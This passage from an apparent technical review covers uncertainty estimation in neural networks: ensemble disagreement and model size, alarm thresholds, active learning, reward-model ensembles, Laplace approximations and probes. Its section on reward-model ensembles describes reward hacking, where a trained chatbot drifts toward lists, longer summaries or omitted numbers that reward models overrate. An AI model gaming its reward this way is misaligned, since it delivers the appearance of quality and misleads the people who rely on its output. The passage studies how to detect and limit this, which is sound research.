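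The risk is clearest when an operator upgrades a model but keeps the old threshold. Suppose the old model makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and the alarm flags 200 cases, including 35 of the errors. A larger model makes only 30 errors, but its scores are lower, so the old threshold flags just 20 cases and catches five errors. If the operator resets the threshold to flag 200 cases again, the alarm catches 21 of the 30 errors, the same 70% as with the old model.

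| System | Total errors | Cases flagged | Errors among accepted cases | Error rate among accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 200 | 15 | 1.9% |
| Larger model, old threshold | 30 | 20 | 25 | 2.6% |
| Larger model, new threshold | 30 | 200 | 9 | 1.1% |

The upgrade raises accuracy from 95 to 97 percent, but with the old threshold, more errors fail to trigger the alarm. An operator who checked only accuracy or only calibration would not notice. The operator should therefore recalculate the threshold for every new model, using data not used in training. The thyroid study shows that this also applies to a model of the same design after retraining.

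Ordinary data are enough to set the rate of false alarms, but to find out what the alarm misses, the operator needs labelled examples of the changes the system is likely to encounter, such as scans from another hospital or roads in bad weather. If the AUROC on these examples has fallen, a new threshold will only trade false alarms against missed cases, and the system needs a different score. Plain confidence and total uncertainty are worth testing, since each did at least as well as the disagreement score in one of the experiments above.

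The operator should then report the error rate among accepted cases, along with the share of cases accepted. Meeting a target during tuning does not replace this measurement. Sadib and colleagues chose their thresholds so that at most 2 percent of the images for which the system suggested no biopsy would be malignant. Among the test images with that suggestion, 14 of 443 were malignant, or 3.2 percent. The error rate also depends on how common cancer is among the patients. More than 70 percent of the nodules in that collection were malignant, and the error rate would be far lower in a population where cancer is rare.

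If an operator checks n accepted cases and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 accepted cases without an error, and each important kind of shift needs a separate test of the same size.

Official guidance on these checks is still developing. The US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical software, has issued *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* as a non-binding draft and put the final version on the B-list of its planned guidance. According to the consultancy Emergo by UL, manufacturers will need to consider measures such as displaying confidence levels and having users check outputs that fall below a threshold. The threshold check depends on someone updating the threshold along with the model.

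*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a separate FDA guidance, covers planned changes to a device's AI. It is final but non-binding. A manufacturer that expects to move to a larger model could use a change control plan to commit in advance to new thresholds and new tests on shifted data.

ISO/IEC TS 25223, *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, is an international technical specification in preparation. The working group responsible for it also deals with functional safety, according to the project page of DIN, the German standards body. The page of ISS, the Serbian standards body, lists it as an approved project, not a published standard. The proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, includes a clause of requirements for uncertainty estimates as well as general advice.

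## What happens when the score decides which data to collect?

A system usually decides which data to collect by ranking inputs by their disagreement scores, so it makes the same choices if all the scores fall evenly. Lower scores can change those choices if they fall more for some inputs than for others, if the system compares them with a fixed threshold, or if it weighs them against something that has not shrunk, such as an expected reward. In some experiments with pretrained language models, choosing data by uncertainty did no better than choosing at random, but those experiments do not show that network size is the reason.

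### Active learning by disagreement

A hospital may hold a million scans but have the money to pay radiologists to label only a thousand. In active learning, the system chooses which thousand. Houlsby and others proposed the best-known rule based on disagreement in 2011, under the name BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement). It works in rounds:

1. Train an ensemble on the labelled examples.
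2. Compute the disagreement score of every unlabelled input.
3. Ask people to label the K inputs with the highest scores.
4. Add the new labels to the training set and retrain, then repeat until the budget runs out or a stopping rule applies.

*Specific Emitter Identification via Active Learning* (2026) follows these steps to recognise individual radio transmitters from their signals, using Monte Carlo dropout to generate the members.

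Because mutual information is symmetric, the disagreement score is also the amount by which learning the label should reduce uncertainty about which member is right, and BALD relies on this second meaning. If two equally trusted members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), learning the label reduces the uncertainty about which one to trust from 0.693 nats to 0.325, and the difference, 0.368, is their score. If both members predict (0.5, 0.5), the label can't favour either of them, so the score is zero and BALD has no reason to request the label. Kirsch adds the condition that training must respond to new data roughly as Bayesian updating would.

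### When a smaller score changes the choice

The table shows made-up scores for three images. In the third column, a larger network gives every image a tenth of its old score. In the last column, the scores fall by different proportions.

| Image | Small network | Larger network, even fall | Larger network, uneven fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

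If the budget covers only one label, BALD picks image A in the first two cases, because dividing every score by ten doesn't change the order. When the scores fall unevenly, it picks B. That choice is worse only if the network would have learned more from A's label, which can't be determined from the scores.

A fixed threshold fails in data collection as it does in an alarm. A system that requests a label whenever the score exceeds 0.05 would request labels for all three images when using the small network, but for none once the scores have fallen evenly in the larger one. If it is set to stop when the highest score drops below 0.05, it would stop before requesting any labels, however much the larger network still had to learn.

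Fellaji and colleagues describe a related problem for systems that score each input only once, as it arrives. If the score can rise as the training set grows, the system may discard an input early that it would later have selected for labelling. Their CIFAR-10 ensembles often showed such a rise.

Uncertainty scores sometimes fall more for some inputs than for others. As Kirsch's MNIST networks widened, clothing ranked above digits slightly more often. That helps when the score is used to flag unfamiliar inputs, but if pictures of clothing had slipped into a pool of unlabelled digits, more of them would have been selected for labelling with the wider networks, even though no digit label would have been correct. More generally, active learning usually starts with a small training set, where the epistemic uncertainty hole can make the scores a poor guide to which data to label.

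Very small scores can also be hard to distinguish from noise. Suppose an engineer has ten language models and can estimate their answer probabilities only by sampling 100 yes-or-no answers from each. Even if all ten had identical probabilities, the estimated score would average about 0.0045 nats and vary by about 0.002 from one question to the next. The estimates would rank two questions with true scores of 0.030 and 0.010 correctly about 98 percent of the time, but this would drop to about 70 percent for true scores of 0.003 and 0.001. Having few ensemble members also makes the score noisy, but that noise shrinks along with the differences between the members, so it does not become a bigger problem when all scores shrink by the same factor.

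### Exploration

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, faces a similar choice about what to try next. So does Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best setting of something expensive to test, such as a chemical recipe. A common rule in both is to choose the option with the highest value of

expected reward + β × uncertainty,

where β sets how adventurous the system is. Here even a perfectly uniform fall matters, because the expected reward does not fall with it. Let option A have an expected reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 1, and option B an expected reward of 9 and an uncertainty of 3. With β = 1, their totals are 11 and 12, so the system tries B. If a larger network cuts both uncertainties to a quarter, the totals are 10.25 and 9.75, and the system stays with A. It then never collects the data that could show B to be better, so the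 mistake can persist.

Raising β to 4 would restore the old choice. Thompson sampling, another common rule, has no such multiplier in its basic form. It picks one ensemble member at random and takes the option that member rates highest, so if the members agree, it always takes the same option. Young lists Bayesian optimisation among the uses at risk from misleading uncertainty estimates but does not test it. Experiments are needed to measure how much exploration a system loses as its networks grow.

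### More data or different data

Even a correct disagreement score can direct money to the wrong data. BALD values an observation by how much it reveals about the model's unknowns, but some of those unknowns may have no bearing on the prediction that matters. Young derives an exact correction. Let J be the unknown, Y the outcome to predict and Z a possible new observation. On average, observing Z reduces the epistemic uncertainty about Y by

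I(J; Z) − I(J; Z | Y),

with both terms computed given the data already in hand. The first term is the information Z provides about the unknown. The second is the information Z would still provide to someone who already knew Y. Young calls this part redundant given the target, and it has to come off because it does not help to predict Y.

Suppose there are two independent switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and only the first affects Y. Observing the second switch provides 0.693 nats of information about the unknowns. Someone who already knew Y would gain the same 0.693 nats from it, so it provides no information about Y. A rule that counts information about all the unknowns would still rate observing the second switch as highly as observing the first.

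The identity also applies to Young's noisy hidden switch, where the epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats. An observation from the region where the switch has no effect contributes nothing to either term, so its value is zero. One observation from the region where the switch matters reduces the uncertainty to 0.146 nats, so its value is 0.368 − 0.146 = 0.222 nats. A second reduces the uncertainty to 0.083 nats.

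In practice, a large dataset usually contains a few examples of the unusual kind. Young's bounds show that these few examples help little. If one observation in 10,000 comes from the informative region, at least a quarter of the original uncertainty remains after 7,800 observations.

More of the same data can even increase the uncertainty. In another of Young's examples, the outcome follows a smooth random curve, and two hypotheses differ only in how much the curve varies beyond the sampled range. More points inside the range cannot favour either hypothesis, but they make each one's predictions outside it more precise, so the two predictions differ more clearly. The epistemic uncertainty rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats as the sample grew from 2 points to 32.

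This seems to contradict Fellaji and colleagues, who proved that new data never raises the score on average. Their proof assumes that labels are independent of each other once the parameters are known. Under that assumption, Young's expression reduces to the information the new label provides about the target, which can't be negative. In the curve example, nearby labels depend on each other even when the true hypothesis is known, because they lie on the same curve. The theorem would apply if the whole curve were treated as part of the unknown.

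An operator cannot tell from a single score which kind of data to collect. Two scans may both score 0.368, one because the hospital has few scans of that type and the other because the answer depends on a blood test that nobody has run. If training has led every ensemble member to spread its probability across several answers, as in Young's ensembles, the score is near zero exactly where one well-chosen observation would help most. BALD could then fail to select that observation even if it were in the pool.

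Young proposes a statistical test for cases where the rival hypotheses are known in advance. If epistemic uncertainty falls significantly as ordinary data accumulate, more of the same data helps. The test never reported a fall in ten runs on a problem where more of the same data could not help, and it detected the fall in all ten runs on a problem where more could help. Finding no significant fall is inconclusive, since the uncertainty may be falling slowly. The test also needs a trustworthy estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which an ordinary ensemble may not provide. A more practical check is to collect a small batch of each kind of data and compare how much each reduces the error on the cases that matter.

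### Comparisons with random selection

Active learning is only worthwhile if it beats random selection. The clearest example of an ensemble failing to do so involves reward models, which predict how much people would like a piece of text. Engineers train these models on people's choices between pairs of texts, which take time and money to collect. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used pairs of summaries. They started every ensemble member from the same pretrained language model with 417 million parameters, gave each a new random final layer and fine-tuned the whole network. At each step, the system drew 16 pairs at random and requested the human choice for the most uncertain one, up to 4,096 choices in all. Selecting pairs by disagreement between members, Thompson sampling or the uncertainty of a single prediction did not work significantly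 better than selecting them at random.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a separate model on all the human choices and treated its probabilities as the truth. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was at most 0.36, so disagreement explained at most about 13 percent of the variation in error. They suspect the ensemble members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model. Model size does not seem to have been the problem, since the correlation rose modestly between 117 million and 1.3 billion parameters. It also rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42.

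A more recent paper, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), tested active selection in online DPO, a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons between its own answers. With models of up to 7 billion parameters, active selection offered little or no benefit over random sampling. The paper attributes this to the rich supply of answers the models generate and to what they learned in pretraining. If so, even a perfect uncertainty score would have helped little. The selection rule used the entropy of predictions and the gap between rewards, not ensemble disagreement, so the result is not evidence of collapse.

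Picking the K highest scores can also select near-copies of the same example. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) tested this rule with simple Bayesian classifiers on top of pretrained image and text models. It had the best average result in only 1.1 percent of cases against other Bayesian rules. Random selection had the best result in 1.7 percent of cases, but against a different group of rules, so the figures do not show which is better. *IDEAL-M3D* (2025), which locates objects in three dimensions from single photographs, uses an ensemble to choose varied examples instead of uncertain ones. The ensemble's members start from different pretrained networks, and the system chooses examples by comparing the members' internal features.

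None of these experiments isolates the effect of model size on data collection. Gleave and Irving ran their active learning test at only one model size. A direct test would train ensembles at several model sizes on the same pool and compare how many labels it takes to reach a given error when examples are selected by disagreement and when they are selected at random.

### Ensembles of reward models

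Reward models also help to train chatbots. The chatbot, or policy, learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. It can therefore learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates, a problem known as reward hacking. Each round of training moves the policy's answers further from those that people originally compared, so the reward model scores increasingly unfamiliar text.

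An ensemble of reward models can help prevent overoptimisation, in which the measured reward rises at the expense of real quality. If five reward models give an answer different scores, the system can subtract a penalty for the disagreement or use the lowest score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that an ensemble almost always worked better than a single reward model. When the policy wrote many answers and kept the highest-scoring one, both methods prevented overoptimisation. With reinforcement learning, preventing it completely also required a small penalty for moving away from the original policy.

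Soon afterwards, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using human preferences rather than the simulated ones in the earlier experiments. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from different random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times. The 25 resulting reward models for each task and size had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. But when one of them picked the best of several answers, models from the same pretraining run rated its choice more favourably than models from other runs did, because pretraining had given them the same errors. This gap persisted from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

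Separate pretraining improved the results. On a summarisation task at the largest size tested, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat those from the original policy 85.3 percent of the time. The win rate was 87.3 percent for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90 percent for one with separate pretraining. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the summaries, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors.

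Even the more varied ensembles missed some hacks entirely. After reinforcement learning, about half of the chatbot's answers were lists, compared with about 8 percent of those in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so penalizing disagreement could not have stopped them.

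Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain this mathematically. In their simplest model, each judge's error is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part u, all independent of each other. With J judges,

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

The error that the judges share does not affect how much they disagree. The next table applies these formulas to five judges whose shared error has a variance of 0.36. Assuming bell-shaped errors, the last row gives Afrin and Shihab's upper limit on the expected amount by which the average score overrates the winner when the policy picks the best of 32 answers.

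| Quantity | Individual variance 0.64 | Individual variance 0.0064 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected disagreement | 0.512 | 0.005 |
| Variance of the average score's error | 0.488 | 0.361 |
| Limit on overrating, best of 32 | 1.84 | 1.58 |

If larger judges lost 99 percent of their individual variance and kept their shared variance, disagreement would fall by 99 percent, but the limit on overrating would fall by only 14 percent. It would therefore be a mistake to optimise harder because disagreement is low.

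As with the invisible loss in language models, the scores cannot identify the shared part without outside evidence of quality or further assumptions.

Afrin and Shihab also tested real reward models on school mathematics problems with checkable answers. In one comparison, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. In another, a small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the judges' scores determined which one was chosen. Using five judges instead of one raised the share of problems where the chosen solution was correct by 2.8 percentage points and reduced overrating. Penalising disagreement between the judges was not clearly better than averaging their scores. But only 3 percent of the language model's attempts were correct, so the methods were hard to tell apart.

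*RewardUQ* (2026) compares uncertainty methods for reward models built on language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, though it tests the more computationally demanding methods only up to 4 billion. Each method produces a range for the reward of an answer, and a preference counts as confident if the two answers' ranges do not overlap. The study's main measure rises with confident correct preferences and falls with confident wrong ones. Gains on this measure diminished as the models grew, which the paper attributes to greater overconfidence in larger models. Ranges that shrink faster than the errors would produce such overconfidence. But the calibration results are evidence against this explanation, since the smaller models were slightly overconfident when they were certain. The study did not train any policies, so it does not show whether larger reward models are easier to hack.

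The computation that ensembles require also limits their use. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) considers them too computationally demanding to run throughout reinforcement learning. It instead has one reward model estimate its own uncertainty, then gives uncertain answers less weight in training. This avoids the need for several models that disagree, but a single model can also be confidently wrong. Checking against known answers can require a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab used 80 mathematics problems to calculate a guaranteed limit on overrating, but the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs of solutions.

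## Can the missing uncertainty be recovered from a trained network?

Researchers can extract disagreement from a single trained network, but no experiment has shown that the disagreement existed before they extracted it. Kirsch has split networks into parts that disagree nearly as much as separately trained networks do, though the splitting itself may have created the differences. Other methods estimate epistemic uncertainty from one network without comparing ensemble members, so the convergence of separately trained networks does not affect them directly. These methods can still miss uncertainty, each for different reasons, and few experiments have tested them at several network sizes.

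### Masking a wide network

Kirsch calls splitting a trained network into sub-networks "implicit ensemble extraction", after the hypothesis that wide networks average many smaller predictors internally. The first version starts from one network trained on MNIST, with 64 times the base width and about 11.6 million weights. Every row and column of each weight matrix gets an on-off switch, and a sub-network keeps only the weights whose row and column are both on. Kirsch trains ten sets of about 13,000 switches, one set per sub-network, and leaves the weights unchanged.

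The sub-networks must classify the training digits well, and their switches must differ. The training therefore minimises

training loss − 2 × I(switches; sub-network),

where I is the mutual information between the switch settings and the choice of sub-network. For a single switch, it is zero if the switch is on in all ten sub-networks, 0.325 nats if it is on in nine, and 0.693 nats, the maximum, if it is on in five. During training, each switch is a probability between 0 and 1, so that gradient descent can adjust it gradually. The formula rewards differences between the switches, not between the predictions.

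The ten sub-networks had nearly the same disagreement scores as ten separately trained networks of the same width, so extracting them from one trained network would save nine training runs. However, widening had already lowered the separately trained networks' score, to half that of the narrowest networks on pictures of clothing. Extraction did not restore the uncertainty that widening had removed.

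Kirsch also compared the entropy of the sub-networks' pooled prediction with that of the original network's prediction. The average entropy gap between clothing and digits was larger for the sub-networks, but the original network's entropy separated the two better. If the sub-networks were the predictors that the network averages, pooling them should roughly reproduce the network's own predictions, but it did not. Kirsch suggests that the ten masks may leave some of the weights unused.

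### Treating image tiles as members

The second version needs no training. Kirsch removes the average pooling from pretrained image classifiers, so that each tile of the image gets its own class scores, and treats the tiles as ensemble members. A ResNet yields up to 7 × 7 = 49 members, and MaxViT, a vision transformer, up to 16 × 16 = 256. Because a ResNet's final layer is linear, its original class scores are the average of the members' scores.

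The test used ImageNet-v2, a harder set of new photographs of the same kinds of objects as ImageNet. Kirsch sorted the images by uncertainty and measured accuracy and loss while including increasingly uncertain ones. For each score, the table gives the covariance for accuracy, then for loss, with minus signs removed. Higher values are better because they mean that performance worsens more as uncertainty rises.

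| Network | Entropy of the original network | Disagreement between tiles | Weighted disagreement between tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, 49 tiles | 0.046 / 0.144 | 0.054 / 0.203 | 0.020 / 0.062 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2, 49 tiles | 0.044 / 0.141 | 0.050 / 0.194 | 0.016 / 0.073 |
| ResNeXt-101, 49 tiles | 0.046 / 0.147 | 0.043 / 0.156 | 0.009 / 0.034 |
| MaxViT, 256 tiles | 0.043 / 0.228 | 0.037 / 0.211 | 0.043 / 0.233 |

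Disagreement between tiles beat the original entropy on both measures for two of the ResNets and on one measure for ResNeXt, but it was worse than entropy for MaxViT at every grid size. A weighted version, which gives more weight to tiles with higher total class scores, did slightly better than entropy on MaxViT but failed badly on the ResNets at the finest grid. The best grid size also varied between networks. An engineer would therefore have to choose the score and the grid for each network, using data kept apart from the final test.

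The 49-tile ResNet ensembles had worse calibration error throughout, probably because averaging the tiles' probabilities gives a flatter prediction than averaging their raw scores. Temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant to improve calibration, reversed this but also removed most of the ensembles' advantage in accuracy and loss. Kirsch calls the results mixed but promising.

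It is also unclear whether disagreement between tiles measures epistemic uncertainty. In a photograph of a dog on a beach, the network may predict "seashore" from the tiles showing sand and a breed from those showing fur, even if it classifies the whole photograph correctly and confidently. An unfamiliar texture that fills the frame could produce the same wrong prediction for every tile, and so a score near zero. Tests on ImageNet-v2 cannot settle this because it contains only familiar kinds of object.

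### Recovered or created?

Disagreement between sub-networks is weak evidence that a network contains an ensemble. Suppose, for example, that four units add up to a network's raw score for "yes". Each contributes +2 on training examples where the answer is yes and −2 where it is no, so any two of them classify the training data correctly. On an unfamiliar input they contribute +3, +1, −2 and −2. The total is zero, so the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.5. The first two units alone give 0.98 and the last two give 0.02, which produces a disagreement score of 0.603 nats.

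The network might be averaging two predictors that give opposite answers, or it might be a single predictor that weighs evidence for and against and that the masks have split in half. The sub-networks' outputs are identical either way.

The training method may also have helped. Kirsch trained the MNIST networks with 10 percent dropout, so they had already learned to work with some units missing, which makes accurate sub-networks easier to find. A comparison with random masks that keep the same number of units would show how much of the disagreement depends on optimising the masks.

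Comparing losses can help show whether disagreement between networks is useful or only a result of damage. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded a copy of a partly trained language model for disagreeing with the original, the spread between the two models' predictions was 2.3 to 2.7 times the spread with an ordinary copy. But the pair's average loss rose by 93 to 106 percent of the added spread, so the loss of their pooled prediction barely changed. The same comparison would work for extracted sub-networks on labelled images, such as distorted digits. If their pooled loss is no lower than the original network's loss, their disagreement may reflect only the damage done by removing units.

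A better control would use networks whose internal disagreement is known in advance. Sixty-four of Kirsch's narrowest networks, placed side by side with no connections between them, have the same total hidden width as the network 64 times as wide. Dividing their output weights by 64 makes the combined network average their raw class scores. Researchers could build one combined network from 64 separately trained narrow networks and another from 64 copies of a single narrow network, then run the same mask training on both and on an ordinary wide network.

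The copies contain no hidden disagreement, so any disagreement that the masks produce from them on clothing images comes from the extraction itself. The separately trained members disagree by a known amount, which a sound method should recover for each image. The result from the ordinary network would support the hypothesis only if the masks produced clearly more disagreement from it than from the copies.

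### Density of internal features

Feature-density methods measure how unusual an input looks to the network. In the best-known version, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, record the features that a trained classifier computes for each training image just before its final layer. They then fit a multidimensional bell curve to the features of each class. The density of a new input with features z is

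q(z) = Σ q(y) q(z | y),

where the sum runs over the classes, q(y) is the share of training images in class y, and q(z | y) is the bell curve for that class. *probly* (2026) gives the epistemic score as the negative logarithm of this density. The entropy of the network's ordinary prediction serves as the aleatoric score.

Suppose a single feature averages 0 in the first class and 10 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. At a value of 20, the classifier is almost certain of the second class, but the density is nearly zero because 20 is ten standard deviations from the nearer average. An ensemble whose members all extrapolate the same way would give this input a disagreement score near zero.

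The method fails under feature collapse, when out-of-distribution inputs get the same features as familiar ones. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) concludes that training must constrain the features. Mukhoti and colleagues use residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input, together with spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch distances. Together these encourage

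K₁ d(x, x′) ≤ d(z, z′) ≤ K₂ d(x, x′),

where d is distance, and K₁ and K₂ are positive constants. The left-hand side keeps different inputs from ending up with the same features, and the right-hand side keeps small changes in the input from having large effects.

Density separated CIFAR-10 photographs from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.972 for disagreement among five networks and 0.944 for a single network's entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues also tested ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-O, a set of out-of-distribution photographs chosen to fool such classifiers. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

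| Network | Single-network entropy | Disagreement among three networks | Feature density |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.507 | 0.555 | 0.594 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 0.504 | 0.580 | 0.632 |
| VGG-16 | 0.505 | 0.566 | 0.517 |

Density and disagreement both worked better in Wide-ResNet-50-2, a version of ResNet-50 with wider inner layers, than in the original, but two widths are too few to establish a trend. In VGG-16, which has no residual connections, density was barely better than chance. Even the best figure, 0.632, is too low for a dependable alarm.

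Density also rose when Mukhoti and colleagues enlarged a training set of clear and ambiguous digits, as it should, since more data should reduce epistemic uncertainty. The entropy of the predictions stayed about the same. In active learning on MNIST, the network reached 90 percent accuracy with 160 labels when images were chosen by density, 155 when they were chosen by disagreement among three networks, and 245 when they were chosen by a single network's entropy.

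Larger networks can have too many features to model reliably from the training data. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, while a typical ImageNet class has about 1,300 training photographs. These are too few to determine how the features vary in all 2,048 directions, so the engineer must make an assumption about the rest. The longer the feature vector, the more the engineer has to assume.

Density also measures whether an input is familiar, not whether the network can predict its label. In Young's hidden-switch problem, new coin flips would be entirely familiar, so the density score would miss the uncertainty, as the ensemble did.

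### Laplace approximations

A Laplace approximation turns one trained network into a distribution over networks. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) describes the method, which starts from the weights found by training with weight decay. These are the most probable weights under a bell-shaped prior. The method then centres a bell curve on these weights, making it narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where the loss is flat. Networks drawn from this curve are used like the members of an ensemble.

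If the network is nearly linear in its weights around the solution, the variance of a raw class score has a closed form, which Rosso and colleagues derive:

Var(f(x)) = J (F + λI)⁻¹ Jᵀ.

J lists how strongly each weight affects the score at x, F is the information the training data provide about the weights, λ is the strength of the prior and I is the identity matrix. For example, if a model with a single weight predicts w · x and has nine training examples at x = 1 with a noise variance of 1, then with λ = 1 the variance of its prediction is 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1 at x = 1 and 10²/(9 + 1) = 10 at x = 10. Where the training data provide no information about the relevant weights, the scale of the variance depends only on λ, which is a chosen setting. An ensemble's variance similarly depends on the scale of its starting weights.

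In Rosso and colleagues' toy problem, the variance eventually fell at the classical rate as the data grew, whatever the strength of the prior. They also show how confidence can hide the variance. If p is the predicted probability of one of two classes, then approximately

variance of the probability = [p(1 − p)]² × variance of the raw score.

With a raw-score variance of 1, this gives 0.0625 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0001 at p = 0.99. A larger, more confident network can therefore show several hundred times less uncertainty in its probabilities even though its weights are no better known. Measured uncertainty can fall this way without any convergence between separately trained networks.

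*Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) treats the shrinking of uncertainty as data is added as a source of overconfidence. It replaces the summed training loss with the average loss, so that adding data does not automatically narrow the distribution. This avoids one kind of false certainty but also discards the usual Bayesian reason for becoming more certain with more evidence.

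The full calculation is impractical for large networks because the curvature matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 135 trillion entries for Kirsch's network with 11.6 million weights. Most practical versions therefore treat only the last layer as uncertain, as Gillis and Trappenberg note. The variance then depends only on the input's features. If an out-of-distribution photograph has the same features as a familiar one, it gets the same low variance, so this method shares the main weakness of feature density.

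There is little direct evidence on how Laplace estimates change with model size. In the closest evidence, Rosso and colleagues used a related method and found that estimated uncertainty rose with ResNet size, but those networks differ mainly in depth.

A simpler approximation gives every weight the same independent uncertainty, so the variance depends only on the length of J. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) compares this estimate with computationally intensive sampling from the posterior on a toy problem. The correlation between the two was high for the smallest networks, dipped at intermediate sizes and recovered to 0.87 at about a million parameters. The recovery began roughly where the parameters outnumbered the training examples. In such networks, the data constrain only a small share of the directions in which the weights can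 vary, and the prior is the same for all the others. A high correlation shows that the estimate tracks the sampled posterior, but it doesn't show that either one tracks the network's actual errors.

Laplace approximations also cover only the neighbourhood of one solution. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that two language models that share the first half of their training have about 63 percent less spread between them than two trained independently. They expect methods built around a single trained solution to miss diversity for the same reason, but they did not measure Laplace approximations.

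### Probes on hidden states

A probe is a small model that predicts another model's errors from its internal activity. For language models, it is often a single linear layer. It takes the hidden state, the list of numbers the model has computed at a given point in the text, and outputs the probability that the model's answer is correct. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* describes two versions, one that uses the hidden state after the last token and one that uses it after the question, before the model answers. Both are trained on questions whose answers someone has marked right or wrong.

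These marks come from outside the model, so they give a probe information that the other methods lack. With it, a probe can in principle detect errors that every member of an ensemble would share. But a probe learns only from the kinds of error in its training data, and stronger models make fewer errors on easy questions, which leaves fewer examples to learn from. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* addresses this shortage by altering the language model so that it becomes uncertain about easy questions, training the probe on the altered model, and then applying the probe to the original model on hard questions. The probe must therefore work on hidden states that differ from those it was trained on.

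Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared spread, entropy and a probe as predictors of a language model's distance from a much stronger one. The table gives R², the share of variation explained, for the largest models they tested in each family. A negative value means the predictor did worse than always guessing the average.

| Family and parameter count | Spread between models | Entropy of one model | Probe |
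|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 405 million | 0.351 | 0.265 | 0.100 |
| DataDecide, 598 million | 0.273 | 0.127 | −0.083 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 0.536 | 0.096 | −1.349 |
| Delphi, 9.7 billion | 0.347 | 0.116 | −1.591 |

The probe was the worst of the three in every family, and by far the worst in the two families with the largest models. But Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted it to only 1,152 contexts, while the hidden state of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model contains 5,120 numbers. A linear probe with more coefficients than examples can easily learn accidental patterns. Turning the spread into a prediction took only two coefficients. The results therefore show that disagreement is more useful when outside evidence is scarce, but not how well a probe would do with many thousands of labelled contexts.

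## Can ensembles be built so that their members keep disagreeing?

Engineers can make ensemble members disagree at any network size, but the added disagreement is often a poor indicator of where the ensemble is wrong. Training the members separately from start to finish produces the most useful disagreement, but it is also the most expensive approach. For the same money, an engineer could train one larger network, which usually predicts better than the ensemble.

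### Conflictual loss

Fellaji and colleagues designed a training method that gives each member a slight bias towards a different class. For a member with weights w and assigned class c, they minimise the conflictual loss

L_c(w) = −Σ [ln P(y | x, w) + λ ln P(c | x, w)],

where the sum runs over the training images x and their labels y. The first term is the usual loss. The second rewards the member for giving class c some probability on every image, whatever the image shows. With λ = 0.05, the effect is the same as adding one invented example of class c for every 20 real ones. Label smoothing pulls all members the same way, whereas conflictual loss pulls them in different directions.

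An ensemble for ten classes needs ten members, one per class. Training this ensemble took only 5 to 12 percent longer than training an ordinary ensemble of ten. The method becomes impractical with many classes, since ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require at least 1,000 members.

The disagreement score then rose with network size in 96 percent of comparisons on MNIST, 98 percent on SVHN and 100 percent on CIFAR-10. With ordinary ensembles, it rose in at most 17 percent of comparisons on any dataset. The score also fell as the training set grew in at least 97 percent of comparisons on each dataset, so the method largely removed the epistemic uncertainty hole. Fellaji and colleagues had designed the loss to make the score fall with more data, and were surprised that it also made the score rise with network size. They suggest that more expressive networks amplify the small biases.

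How well a score identifies unfamiliar images and wrong answers is a better test of its usefulness than whether it rises with network size. Multiplying an ordinary ensemble's score by the number of weights in each member could also make it rise, but would add no information about any input. Each table cell gives the result for an ordinary ensemble, then for one trained with conflictual loss. The detection figures are AUROCs.

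| Measure | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean disagreement score | 0.014 → 0.245 | 0.079 → 0.427 | 0.102 → 0.507 |
| Detection of out-of-distribution images | 0.883 → 0.862 | 0.772 → 0.782 | 0.691 → 0.742 |
| Detection of misclassified images | 0.934 → 0.932 | 0.826 → 0.782 | 0.748 → 0.741 |
| Accuracy | 93.5% → 93.9% | 69.0% → 69.3% | 61.6% → 61.8% |

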